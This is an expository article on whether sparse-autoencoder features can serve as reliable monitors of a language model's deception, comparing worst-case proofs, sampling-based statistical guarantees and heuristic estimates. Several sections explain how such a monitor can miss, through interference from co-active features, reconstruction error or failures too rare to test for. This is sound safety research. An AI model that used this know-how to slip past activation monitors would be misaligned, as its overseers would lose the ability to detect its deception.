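# Heuristic arguments and statistical guarantees as substitutes for proofs about learned features

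## Dictionary features and the claims made about them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list called the dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature. Many features have a recognisable trigger, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. This interests AI safety researchers because, if a feature were active whenever a model was about to deceive its user, a developer could monitor that feature and step in. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) lists this kind of monitoring among the uses of a good dictionary.

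The plan depends on how a feature behaves on inputs nobody has examined. A proof covering every input would be the strongest support, but for networks of realistic size such proofs are mostly infeasible or give bounds too loose to use. Researchers have therefore turned to weaker assurances: statistical guarantees, which use samples to bound how often a failure occurs, and heuristic estimates, which are best guesses computed from the network's structure under stated assumptions.

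### How a sparse autoencoder works

For each token (a word or piece of a word), every layer of a language model computes a list of $n$ numbers, the activation vector $x$. An SAE encodes this vector and then rebuilds it. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, write the two steps as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

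and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the same pair.

The left-hand equation is the encoder. For feature $i$, it multiplies $x$ by a weight vector $w_i$ (one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and adds a constant $b_i$ to give a single number, the feature's reading. The function $\sigma$ then keeps some readings and sets the rest to zero. The right-hand equation is the decoder. It multiplies each nonzero reading $f_i(x)$ by that feature's direction $d_i$ (one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) and adds up the results. The dictionary has $M$ features, many more than $n$, but nearly all of them are zero on any one token.

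Early SAEs used ReLU as $\sigma$, which replaces negative readings with zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead* that when a feature is absent, its reading is low but not always negative, so ReLU lets some false positives through. Lowering $b_i$ removes them but also understates every genuine activation. Their alternative, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own threshold $\theta_i$, leaves readings above it unchanged, and sets lower ones to zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) instead use TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest readings on each token, so whether a feature is active depends partly on the other readings.

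Training a JumpReLU SAE means minimising

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0,$$

where the second term counts the active features and $\lambda$ sets the price of each. (TopK needs no price, because $k$ fixes the count.) Nothing in this formula refers to a concept. People attach a label such as "Arabic script" or "deception" afterwards, once they have looked at inputs on which the feature is active. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" for just this reason, to keep them apart from the concepts that a model is supposed to contain. The threshold is also a by-product of the price $\lambda$. It settles where one more active feature stops paying for itself in better reconstruction, and that need not be where a monitor would make the fewest mistakes.

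The reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$ is the part of the activation vector that the active features fail to reproduce. Lieberum and colleagues measure it as the share of the variance in $x$ left unexplained, and as the damage to the model's next-token predictions when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$. Unexplained variance was roughly the same wherever in the network they trained an SAE. But the damage was consistently greater in the residual stream, the running total through which each layer passes its results to later ones, so even a small error there can considerably worsen the predictions.

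### Why feature directions overlap

A space of $n$ dimensions can hold at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another. Activation vectors at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), while the Gemma Scope dictionaries for that layer have between about 16,400 and about a million features. Most of the features' directions therefore cannot be at right angles to all the others.

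The language model itself may also store more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that networks do this by giving features almost-perpendicular directions, whose possible number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, $n$. As a result, one active feature looks like a slight activation of others. In one of the paper's toy networks, five features shared two dimensions and, once each was rare enough, arranged themselves as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 adds about 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour and subtracts about 0.81 from the reading of each of the other two features. The arrangement is useful because the features are seldom active together, and a threshold can filter out small amounts of interference.

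The same arithmetic holds in any number of dimensions. Suppose the network's activation vector is $x = \sum_j s_j d_j + e$, where $s_j$ is the strength at which feature $j$ is really present and $e$ is whatever the dictionary does not cover. The reading of feature $i$ is then

$$w_i \cdot x + b_i \;=\; (w_i \cdot d_i)\,s_i \;+\; \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot d_j)\,s_j \;+\; w_i \cdot e \;+\; b_i .$$

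The first term is the feature's own signal. The sum after it is the interference, which is what the other active features add to the reading because their directions overlap with this one. Nobody can observe the true strengths $s_j$ in a real model. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) makes the corresponding split with the SAE's own activations, and $e$ is then the reconstruction error.

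Interference between two directions depends on how often and how strongly they are active together, as well as on their overlap. Two directions that lie close together but are never active on the same token do not interfere. For the decoder's directions, Costa and Tolooshams define the average interaction of a pair as the product of the overlap $d_i \cdot d_j$, the frequency with which both are active, and the average product of their strengths when they are. They trained SAEs with 40 active features per token on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. In the versions whose encoder was free to differ from the decoder, as it is in Gemma Scope, the absolute values of the interactions summed to roughly 40–50 percent of the reconstruction's average squared length. Positive and negative terms partly cancelled, leaving a net 15–25 percent. The overlap between encoder and decoder directions, $w_i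 \cdot d_j$, stayed near zero for the pairs most strongly active together, so a dictionary with heavily overlapping decoder directions can still give readings with fairly little interference.

How often features occur together also affects the interference in a monitor's readings. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes alternating interference, where one feature is present and the other absent, from simultaneous interference, where both are present. If independent features each occur with probability $p$, the chance of alternating interference grows in proportion to $p$, and the chance of simultaneous interference in proportion to $p^2$. Simultaneous interference is therefore a minor concern for any one pair of rare features, but a monitor's reading includes the summed interference from all the other features active on the token, and there are usually dozens.

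That sum also need not behave like noise. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders to compress records of which words occur together in Wikipedia text. They found that features which tend to occur together can settle into directions that reinforce one another, so that "December", for example, helps to reconstruct "Christmas". They caution that this alignment reflects correlations in the training data, so the interference no longer lines up properly with the signal on inputs where those correlations differ, which bears directly on safety uses.

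### Firing, effect and completeness

Bricken and colleagues name three conditions that make a dictionary useful for understanding a network, each corresponding to a different kind of claim. The conditions are that users can tell when each feature is active, that they can tell what it does downstream, and that the features together account for a significant portion of what the layer does.

A *firing claim* is about which inputs make a feature active. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model and found a feature that they took to mark Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active. The proportion rose from 25 percent where the feature was barely active to 98 percent at activations above 5, so when the feature is strongly active, Arabic script is usually present. The converse held less well. The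 feature was inactive on several instances of the prefix "al-", where a second Arabic-script feature fired instead. A monitor that must not miss anything needs a feature that is active whenever its target is present. The researchers acknowledge that the example is favourable. They picked features that were easy to check, and Arabic script occupies known blocks of character codes, whereas deception has no such marker.

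An *effect claim* is about how the model's output changes when someone removes or alters the feature. To test one, Bricken and colleagues ran the model up to the feature's layer, subtracted the Arabic feature's contribution and let the rest of the model run. Its predictions of Arabic characters got worse. The test was useful because an SAE trains on activations alone, so a feature could in principle reflect a pattern in the text that the network never uses.

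A *completeness claim* is a claim that the features capture everything in the activations that matters to some behaviour. Gao and colleagues tested this for next-token prediction by replacing GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstruction from an SAE of 16 million features. The patched model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2 percent on an older metric, which compares the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues prefer the compute figure because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well on the older metric.

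Some of the shortfall may come from the encoder's form. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that a ReLU or JumpReLU feature can only separate inputs by a flat boundary, and that TopK features depend on differences of angle. The dictionary can miss a concept laid out in some other shape, or spread it across several entries.

None of the three claims implies another. A feature might fire on every deceptive sentence yet have no influence on what the model writes. It might also fire reliably and have the expected effect while the model deceives by another route, through the reconstruction error, where no feature would show it. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) observe this distinction in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, asking whether an SAE's reconstruction preserves a model's predictions and setting aside whether any single feature means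 what its label suggests.

### How strongly a claim can be asserted

Each of these claims can be made at different strengths. A monitor depends on the firing claim, which is that the feature is active whenever the concept is present. A miss is an input where the concept is present but the feature is inactive.

The strongest claim is a worst-case bound, which states that no input $x$ in a specified set $S$ produces a miss. It requires no assumption about which inputs will occur, and it holds even if someone deliberately searches $S$ for a failure. Its weakness is that it applies only to $S$, so a proof about all ten-token prompts does not cover prompts of eleven tokens.

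A statistical guarantee gives up some of the inputs in exchange for being easier to obtain. It has the form

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}(\text{miss}) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{with confidence } 1 - \delta,$$

where $D$ is a stated distribution of inputs. The two small numbers do different jobs. $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs on which the monitor may fail, while $\delta$ allows for the chance that the sample behind the guarantee was a lucky one. The certificate that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal derive for their completeness claim has this form, except that it limits an average loss instead of a frequency. A bare measurement such as the 81 percent for Arabic script falls short of a guarantee until somebody fixes the distribution, accounts for how they chose the feature and works out the margin of error.

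The third option is a heuristic estimate, a best guess at the probability of a miss based on the weights and any available arguments. It typically treats quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason not to. The estimate may be very accurate, and it can cover events too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. But its error has no proven bound, and a new argument can change the estimate by a large factor.

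### A monitor with one hundred small disturbances

These assurances can be compared on one constructed problem, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

A monitor reads a single feature, said to mark deception, and raises an alarm when the reading reaches 1. When the concept is present it contributes 2 to the reading. Another 100 features are active on the same token, and each shifts the reading by 0.02, some up and some down. The constant and the reconstruction error contribute nothing. With the concept present, the reading is

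$$R = 2 + \sum_{j=1}^{100} 0.02\,\epsilon_j, \qquad \epsilon_j = +1 \text{ or } -1,$$

and the monitor misses when the sum of the shifts falls below −1. With 60 shifts down and 40 up, the sum is −0.4, the reading is 1.6 and the alarm sounds. With 80 down and 20 up, the reading is 0.8 and the deception passes unnoticed. The tipping point is 76 shifts down.

One hundred active features is a plausible number, since Gao and colleagues ran many of their comparisons at 128. Equal shifts are a simplification because real ones vary in size across features and tokens. The example also assumes that the concept always contributes its full 2 and that the label "deception" is right. It addresses only one part of one firing claim, namely whether interference can hide a signal that is present.

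The answer depends on how the signs $\epsilon_j$ combine, which the set-up does not specify. All 100 shifts could point down at once, though nothing in the set-up makes that likely. A developer who wants to rely on this monitor has to ask what assurance about the miss they can get and how useful it would be.

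## Why proofs about learned features give weak bounds

A worst-case bound for the monitor has to hold for every combination of signs the set-up allows, including the one where all 100 shifts are negative. In that case they sum to 100 × −0.02 = −2, which cancels the concept's contribution. The reading is then 0 and no alarm sounds, so no proof from the set-up alone can rule out a miss.

The problem gets worse as more features become active. Suppose $m$ features each shift the reading by $a$, up or down. The lowest possible sum is $-ma$, but the typical sum is much smaller. Squaring the sum gives $m$ terms equal to $a^2$, plus cross terms for every pair of features. If the signs are unrelated and equally likely to be up or down, the cross terms average to zero. The mean square is then $ma^2$, and the typical size of the sum is its square root, $a\sqrt{m}$. With $a = 0.02$:

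| Active features | Lowest possible sum | Typical size of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.5 | 0.10 |
| 50 | −1.0 | 0.14 |
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.20 |
| 400 | −8.0 | 0.40 |

A proof succeeds with up to 50 active features, because the reading cannot fall below 1. The proof fails at 51, even though the typical disturbance is still only about a seventh of the size needed to hide the signal.

The proof would work if someone also showed that at least 25 of the 100 shifts always point up, because then the sum could not fall below −1 and the alarm would always sound. The direction of each shift is easy to check. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature never has a negative activation, so the direction of its shift depends only on the sign of its overlap with the monitored feature, which anyone can compute from the weights. It is harder to determine which features can be active together. With thousands of features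 to choose from, the proof would have to show that no input activates 76 downward-pushing features and only 24 upward-pushing ones, and that depends on everything the network does before this layer.

### Accuracy proofs for a small transformer

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether knowledge of a network's internal workings could supply such facts. They trained 151 small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest, a task they call max-of-k. Each model had a single attention layer, which sets how much weight each number receives. The models were right on 99.92 percent of sequences on average. By examining the models' parameters, the researchers found that the layer gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number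 one smaller, then copies the number it has weighted most heavily.

Each proof by Gross and colleagues gives a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all $64^4$ sequences, about 16.8 million. Like the certificate of Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, the bound concerns an average, but it does not rest on a sample. The proof assumes worst-case values for any part of the network that the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies, measuring a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry it out. The table gives the average bounds for five of these strategies.

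| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force: run every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without an averaging step | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder bound on one component | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof is named for the amount of computation it needs, which grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It relies on a property of attention. If a model answers correctly on certain simple sequences, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it also answers correctly on the more varied sequences that combine them. Using this property cuts the arithmetic by a factor of about four million and lowers the accuracy bound by less than five percentage points.

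The sub-cubic proofs save another factor of 16 by taking the worst case of different components separately, but this quickly weakens the bound. Suppose one component adds $k$ to a score and another subtracts the same $k$, where $k$ varies between 0 and 10 with the input. The total is always 0. But a proof that treats the components separately can show only that the total is at least −10, because it adds the first one's minimum, 0, to the second one's minimum, −10, even though the two never occur on the same input. Gross and colleagues recover some of the loss by moving the average behaviour of one component into the other before taking any worst cases, which is the averaging step in the table.

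The bound in the last row is vacuous. It applies to the same models that answer 99.92 percent of sequences correctly, so all of the looseness comes from the proof.

Short proofs have a clear advantage on longer inputs. For sequences of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof certified 88.4 percent accuracy in under two minutes.

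### How small errors compound

The attention scores in these models come from multiplying four matrices. Nearly all of the result follows one simple pattern, in which the score rises with the size of the number. A short proof can compute that pattern exactly, but it then has to bound the rest.

Gross and colleagues removed the leading patterns from each matrix in the model they studied most closely. What was left could change the difference between two scores by at most 1.85, while the score itself rises by about 7 for each step up in the number, or roughly 440 over the whole range from 0 to 63. But they found the 1.85 by multiplying out the matrices, which is the work a shorter proof is supposed to avoid. A method that needs less computation measures the overall size of each of the four leftover matrices and multiplies the sizes together, but it gives a bound of 2,732, about six times the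 full range of the score.

The matrices looked like noise, and noise from different sources mostly cancels. But multiplying their sizes allows for the worst case, in which every matrix stretches the direction where the previous one produced its largest error. The monitor example has the same problem, with shifts instead of matrices. A deep network repeats the calculation at every layer, so even modest overestimates can compound until the final bound rules nothing out.

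### Why a lack of structure is hard to prove

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the max-of-k project, concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the paper, argues that proof is too strict a standard. A proof has to account for every way parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds an error term, which the proof has to bound in the worst case.

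These errors often stay small because nothing coordinates them, and it is very hard to prove that a pattern is absent. For example, about a tenth of the known digits of π are 0, and mathematicians expect this to continue because there is no apparent reason for any digit to be favoured. But nobody has proved it, or even proved that 0 keeps appearing forever. Similarly, a cryptographic hash function scrambles a file into a short string of bits, and about half of all inputs should give a string that starts with 0. For some of these functions, a proof of this seems out of reach even though the algorithm is public.

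ARC also gives the example of an image model in which a neuron that detects curves feeds a later neuron that also detects curves. Researchers would conclude from the connecting weights that the first helps to activate the second. To prove this, they would have to show that no other neuron fires on the same curves and cancels the effect. In practice, they assume that there is no such "anti-curve detector" until someone finds one.

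For the deception monitor, the corresponding assumption is that no mechanism makes the downward-pushing features active together. This assumption may be true but have no feasible proof. It may also be false, since Prieto and colleagues found that features that occur together can end up with related directions. A failed proof attempt does not show which is the case.

ARC therefore prefers heuristic estimates. Its estimate for the max-of-k models approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and it came much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proofs did.

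### Can better understanding tighten the proofs?

Gross and colleagues are less inclined to blame proof itself. They argue that the difficulties in their proofs are difficulties in understanding the network, and some of their results support this. When the attention scores in a model followed the simple pattern more closely, proofs that relied on that pattern gave tighter bounds at the same length. Understanding the leftover matrices better also helped. After removing the two leading patterns from each matrix, the researchers found that any two input numbers had similar overlaps with each of the model's internal coordinates. They used this to obtain an error bound of 5.67 without multiplying out all four matrices. This bound is about three times the true value, while the crude method's bound was more than a thousand times the true value.

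Because understanding a network is linked to the tightness of the bounds, proofs can also test explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging explanations of how networks work, describes the method as a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. A good explanation should give a tight bound with little computation.

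Understanding may help only up to a point. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, humanly intelligible reason why errors don't compound across layers. Finding a mechanism that makes the errors cancel would shorten the proof, but if they cancel only because nothing aligns them, there is no mechanism to find and ARC's objection still applies.

Another possibility is to train the objects in the proof so that they are easier to verify. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries this with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that uses a single set of features to reconstruct activations at many layers at once. Its proof works through the network one layer at a time. Let $\hat{a}_l$ be the reconstruction of layer $l$ from the features, $f_l$ the function the layer computes, and $\varepsilon_l$ a bound on the distance between the true activations and $\hat{a}_l$. Then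 one can take

$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \lVert f_l(\hat{a}_{l-1}) - \hat{a}_l \rVert,$$

where $K_l$ is the most by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. The first term is the error inherited from earlier layers, and the second is new error at this one. The inherited part can grow very fast. If each layer could double a distance, ten layers would multiply an early error by 1,024.

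The new error comes partly from features acting together. A typical neuron adds up its inputs and sets negative totals to zero, so its output can differ from the sum of the outputs for each feature alone. If one feature contributes +1 and another −1, the neuron's output is 0, but the outputs for each feature alone add up to 1. The proof therefore keeps only the feature with the largest contribution at each neuron, the dominant feature, and counts the others as error. In ordinary crosscoders trained on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the dominant feature supplied on average only 30 percent of the total contribution, measured in absolute values, and the other 70 percent went into the error term.

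Training can make a dictionary considerably easier to reason about. Penalizing the non-dominant contributions during training raised the dominant share to 60 percent while barely worsening reconstruction. A stronger penalty raised it to 80 percent but increased the reconstruction loss by about 20 percent. With a moderate penalty, the dominant features alone kept 63 percent of the performance recovered by the full reconstruction, compared with 10 percent without a penalty.

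However, the penalty changes only the dictionary. The language model still computes what it did before, and anything the simpler dictionary fails to capture becomes reconstruction error. The second layer's reconstruction had lost half its original fidelity to the model's predictions at the setting that gave the 80 percent share. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports useful bounds within a single layer of neurons, but the bound for the full model remains vacuous.

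Proofs can also succeed when they cover a limited range of cases. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses software for verifying neural networks to find circuits, the small subnetworks thought to be responsible for a behaviour. It can guarantee that a circuit matches the full network throughout a continuous range of inputs, or while the components outside the circuit vary over a continuous range. These guarantees are substantially stronger than those of the usual sampling methods, which test a circuit only at selected points. But they hold only within the chosen range, so a monitor that has to work on arbitrary text would need an argument that its inputs stay within that range.

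### Certificates for recovered features

Even a tight proof about one dictionary may not hold for another. SAE training starts from random numbers, and changing the seed that generates them can change the learned features. A safety argument that a model "contains" a deception feature would be stronger if the feature reappeared every time the dictionary was retrained.

In *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, a preprint revised in November 2026, Tajfar and Tajfar derive certificates for this kind of stability. They use artificial data made by combining directions from a list of 384, so the true features are known in advance. They trained an SAE with 1,024 dictionary directions on this data three times, using a different seed each time. In their main comparison, a true feature counts as recovered if some dictionary direction lies within about 22 degrees of it (a cosine of at least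 0.927).

One of their certificates uses only the triangle inequality for angles. Suppose a dictionary direction is 18 degrees from a true feature, and its closest counterpart in a second dictionary is 3 degrees from that direction. The counterpart is then at most 21 degrees from the true feature, which is close enough to guarantee that the feature counts as recovered in the second dictionary too. If the counterpart were 10 degrees from the direction, the bound would be 28 degrees, which is too large to establish whether the feature was recovered.

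None of the certificates was wrong in any of the tests. In a synthetic dictionary with small amounts of added noise, many features received a certificate. The angle certificate covered 141 features with no noise, 127 at a noise level of 0.03, and 15 at 0.3.

It covered none between SAEs trained from different seeds, or between the halfway point and the end of a single training run. Over the second half of training, the directions near a typical true feature moved by 21 or 22 degrees, while the typical margin was 3 to 5 degrees. Other certificates, which confirm that a feature remains unrecovered, applied in some of these cases, but only where the second dictionary had no direction near the feature, so they added no information.

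At the end of training, 55 percent of the true features counted as recovered with only one or two of the three seeds. Much of this variation was not visible in the overall recovery rate. The number of recovered features differed by only 12 between two of the seeds, but 134 features counted as recovered with one of those seeds and not the other.

The 55 percent figure depends heavily on the threshold. The average cosine between a true feature and its best match was about 0.90, just below the cutoff of 0.927, so small movements changed whether many features counted as recovered. With a cutoff of 0.8, each of the three dictionaries recovered at least 97 percent of the features, and no more than 7 percent can have changed status. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that precise directions vary with the seed, but much weaker evidence that whole concepts appear and disappear.

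Tajfar and Tajfar are independent researchers, and their preprint has not been peer reviewed. They tested toy models and small dictionaries, not real language models, though they cite earlier reports of seed dependence in real ones. AI agents drafted the proofs, the experiment code and the text, and another AI agent reviewed the proofs. No human mathematician apart from the authors has checked the proofs, and eight statements still have unresolved points from the AI review.

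A proof about the deception monitor would still hold despite changes between seeds, provided that the developer kept using the same dictionary. The changes matter when the developer retrains the SAE, or claims that the feature belongs to the language model and isn't just a product of one training run. The certificates are of limited help in either case because computing them requires both dictionaries, so the developer can use them to confirm that a feature has survived retraining, but not to guarantee beforehand that it will.

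## What held-out samples can guarantee about a feature

A developer who cannot prove that the deception monitor always works can still test it. They collect inputs on which the concept is present, run the monitor on each one and count the misses. They don't need to know how the 100 shifts combine, because running the network on each input produces the actual combination. They then have to infer the miss rate on untested inputs from the misses in the sample.

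### Two bounds on the miss rate

Hoeffding's inequality limits the average of any quantity whose values lie in an interval of known width $\Delta$. Suppose the developer draws $N$ inputs independently from a distribution $D$. Let $\hat\mu$ be the quantity's average over the sample and $\mu$ its average over $D$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mu \le \hat\mu + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

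To bound a miss rate, the developer scores each input 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, so $\Delta = 1$. With 3 million draws, no misses and $\delta = 0.05$, the inequality bounds the miss rate at about 0.0007, or one in 1,400.

That is a weak result for such a large sample. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold even for quantities that spend half their time at each end of the interval, whereas a rare event hardly varies at all. The exact binomial bound does better because it uses the fact that a miss either happens or doesn't. If the miss rate is $p$, then $N$ independent draws contain no misses with probability $(1-p)^N$. Any rate above $\varepsilon$ would therefore give a clean run with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Setting that figure to at most $\delta$ gives the number of draws needed:

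$$N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Xueping Gao, 2026), a study of monitors that read a model's activations, uses this formula to calculate how many examples are needed to certify an alarm threshold. A 5 percent limit at 95 percent confidence requires 59 examples. By the same formula, a limit of one in a million requires just under 3 million, so the clean run that gave a limit of one in 1,400 with Hoeffding's inequality gives one in a million with this formula.

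| Limit on the miss rate (95% confidence, no misses) | Draws needed, exact binomial | Draws needed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | about 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 1.5 trillion |

If the sample contains misses, the exact bound is the highest miss rate at which a count that low or lower would still have probability $\delta$. One miss in 3 million draws raises the bound from 1.0 to about 1.6 per million. Hoeffding's inequality remains useful for quantities with many possible values, such as a model's prediction loss.

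Both bounds require that the draws are independent, that they come from the distribution on which the monitor will run, and that the developer chose the feature and its threshold before looking at the test data.

The 95 percent refers to the random draw of the sample, not the probability that this particular monitor meets the limit, which would also depend on how common such good monitors are. Suppose the monitor's true miss rate is slightly above one in a million, and 100 developers each test it on their own 3 million inputs. About five of them will see no misses and report a false limit, and they will have no way to tell from their data that it is false. Raising the confidence to 99.9 percent takes 6.9 million draws, only a little over twice as many. A limit ten times lower takes ten times as many draws, so some failures are too rare to test for with any practical sample size.

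The concept also has to be present in all 3 million draws. If deception were as rare as Arabic script is in Bricken and colleagues' data (0.13 percent), the developer would have to search about 2.3 billion inputs and would need a way to recognise deception without relying on the monitor.

### How often real features and monitors miss

Features in current dictionaries miss much more often than one time in a million. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, took 15 snippets of text on which a feature was active, had a language model write ten similar ones, and checked whether the feature fired on those too. The average feature fired on 92 to 94 percent of the new snippets in Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 65,000 features, and on 85 to 87 percent in dictionaries with about a million.

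Some features with clear labels still failed to fire on many new snippets. In one of the million-feature dictionaries, 1,347 features scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, but 82 of them fired on half the new snippets or fewer. Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that stopped firing when the text was shortened, which removed 79 percent of the sampled features in the largest dictionaries. Ten snippets per feature are enough to estimate an average over many features, but not to give a guarantee about a single one. A feature that fired on all ten could still have a miss rate of 26 percent, by the exact binomial bound.

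A developer could eliminate misses by lowering the threshold until the monitor always raises the alarm. A guarantee about misses is therefore useful only alongside one about false alarms, which needs a second sample of inputs without the concept. Xueping Gao shows that limiting false alarms can leave many misses. One monitor for high-stakes requests, which combined activations with the words of the request, ranked a high-stakes request above an ordinary one about 96 percent of the time. But at a threshold certified to give at most 5 percent false alarms, it caught only 64 percent of the high-stakes requests.

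### A certificate for a whole dictionary

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's certificate for their completeness claim, published in June 2026, rests on Hoeffding's inequality.

Let $R(M)$ be the average loss of a language model $M$ on sequences of 32 tokens drawn from $D$. The loss on each token, in bits, is $-\log_2$ of the probability the model gave it. Hoeffding's inequality applies only to bounded losses, and this loss has no upper limit because a model can give the right token a probability near zero. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore average each predicted distribution with the uniform distribution over the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. All losses then lie in an interval of width $\Delta = \log_2(1+V)$, which is about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B.

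They compare the model with two altered versions. In the first, which they call the SAE-based proxy, the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation vector at the chosen layer, and the later layers run as usual. The second can use only some of the features. To choose them, the researchers run 2.24 million tokens of separate calibration text through the model, keep the 64 largest features on each token, and put every feature that turns up at least once into a pool $G$. The restricted proxy $h_G$ ignores all features outside the pool. The framework rests on the inequality

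$$R(M) \le R(h_G) + \epsilon_{\text{loss}} + \Delta\eta.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{loss}}$ is the reconstruction gap, the average absolute difference in loss between the model and the unrestricted proxy, so the model's average loss exceeds the unrestricted proxy's by at most this gap. The two proxies behave identically unless an input requires a feature outside the pool, which happens with probability $\eta$. Their losses on such an input differ by at most $\Delta$, which gives the mismatch term $\Delta\eta$.

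Nobody knows the three quantities on the right exactly, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal estimate each on $N$ held-out sequences and apply Hoeffding's inequality three times, allowing each application a third of the total failure probability $\delta$. With hats marking the estimates and $c_k$ standing for a sampling correction, the certificate is

$$R(M) \le \hat R(h_G) + \hat\epsilon_{\text{loss}} + \Delta\hat\eta + 2c_3 + c_6, \qquad \text{where } c_k = \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

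The restricted proxy's loss and the mismatch term each need a correction of $c_3$. The reconstruction gap needs a slightly larger correction, $c_6$, because its bound uses a two-sided version of the inequality.

For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 sequences and $\delta = 0.05$, the restricted proxy's loss is 6.21 bits, the reconstruction gap 0.92 and the mismatch term 0.05. The sampling corrections add 0.75, for a total of 7.92 bits.

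A stricter version of the bound must hold for every possible pool of the same size at once. It adds the logarithm of the number of such pools to $\ln(3/\delta)$ in one of the two $c_3$ corrections, which raises the bound for layer 30 to 13.74 bits. The statistics don't require this, because the researchers fix the pool before drawing the test sequences. They offer it as a stress test, and call a result non-vacuous when even the stricter bound is below $\log_2 V$, the loss of a uniform guess. All three models passed with a few thousand sequences. The losses and bounds below are in bits.

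| Model | Sequences | Model's measured loss | Direct Hoeffding bound | SAE certificate | Stricter version | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2,000 | 7.19 | 7.62 | 9.18 | 13.96 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 3,008 | 5.94 | 6.34 | 8.34 | 16.91 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5,008 | 5.30 | 5.59 | 8.24 | 16.46 | 16.97 |

The result for Llama depends heavily on where in the model the SAE is placed. The "floor" in the next table is the certificate's value when the test sample is so large that the sampling corrections vanish.

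| Llama-3-8B layer | Restricted proxy's loss | Reconstruction gap | Floor | Sequences needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 26.29 | never |
| 8 | 15.15 | 9.86 | 25.24 | never |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 19.32 | never |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 17.05 | never |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 450,000 |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 10.72 | 150,000 |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 10.55 | 90,000 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 10,000 |

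At layers 4 to 16 the floor is above the 16.97 bits of a uniform guess, so no amount of test data can help. With the SAE at layer 8, the patched model's top prediction almost never matched the original's, while at layer 30 it matched on 67 percent of tokens. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal traced the errors through later layers and found that reconstructions at early layers were less accurate and that the next few layers amplified their errors severely. At layers 24 to 30 the errors barely grew. GPT-2 Small showed much less variation between layers, so the pattern may be specific to this model and its SAEs.

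### How much the certificate establishes

A uniform guess is a very weak baseline because it treats every token in the vocabulary as equally likely. A predictor that used only token frequencies would easily beat it.

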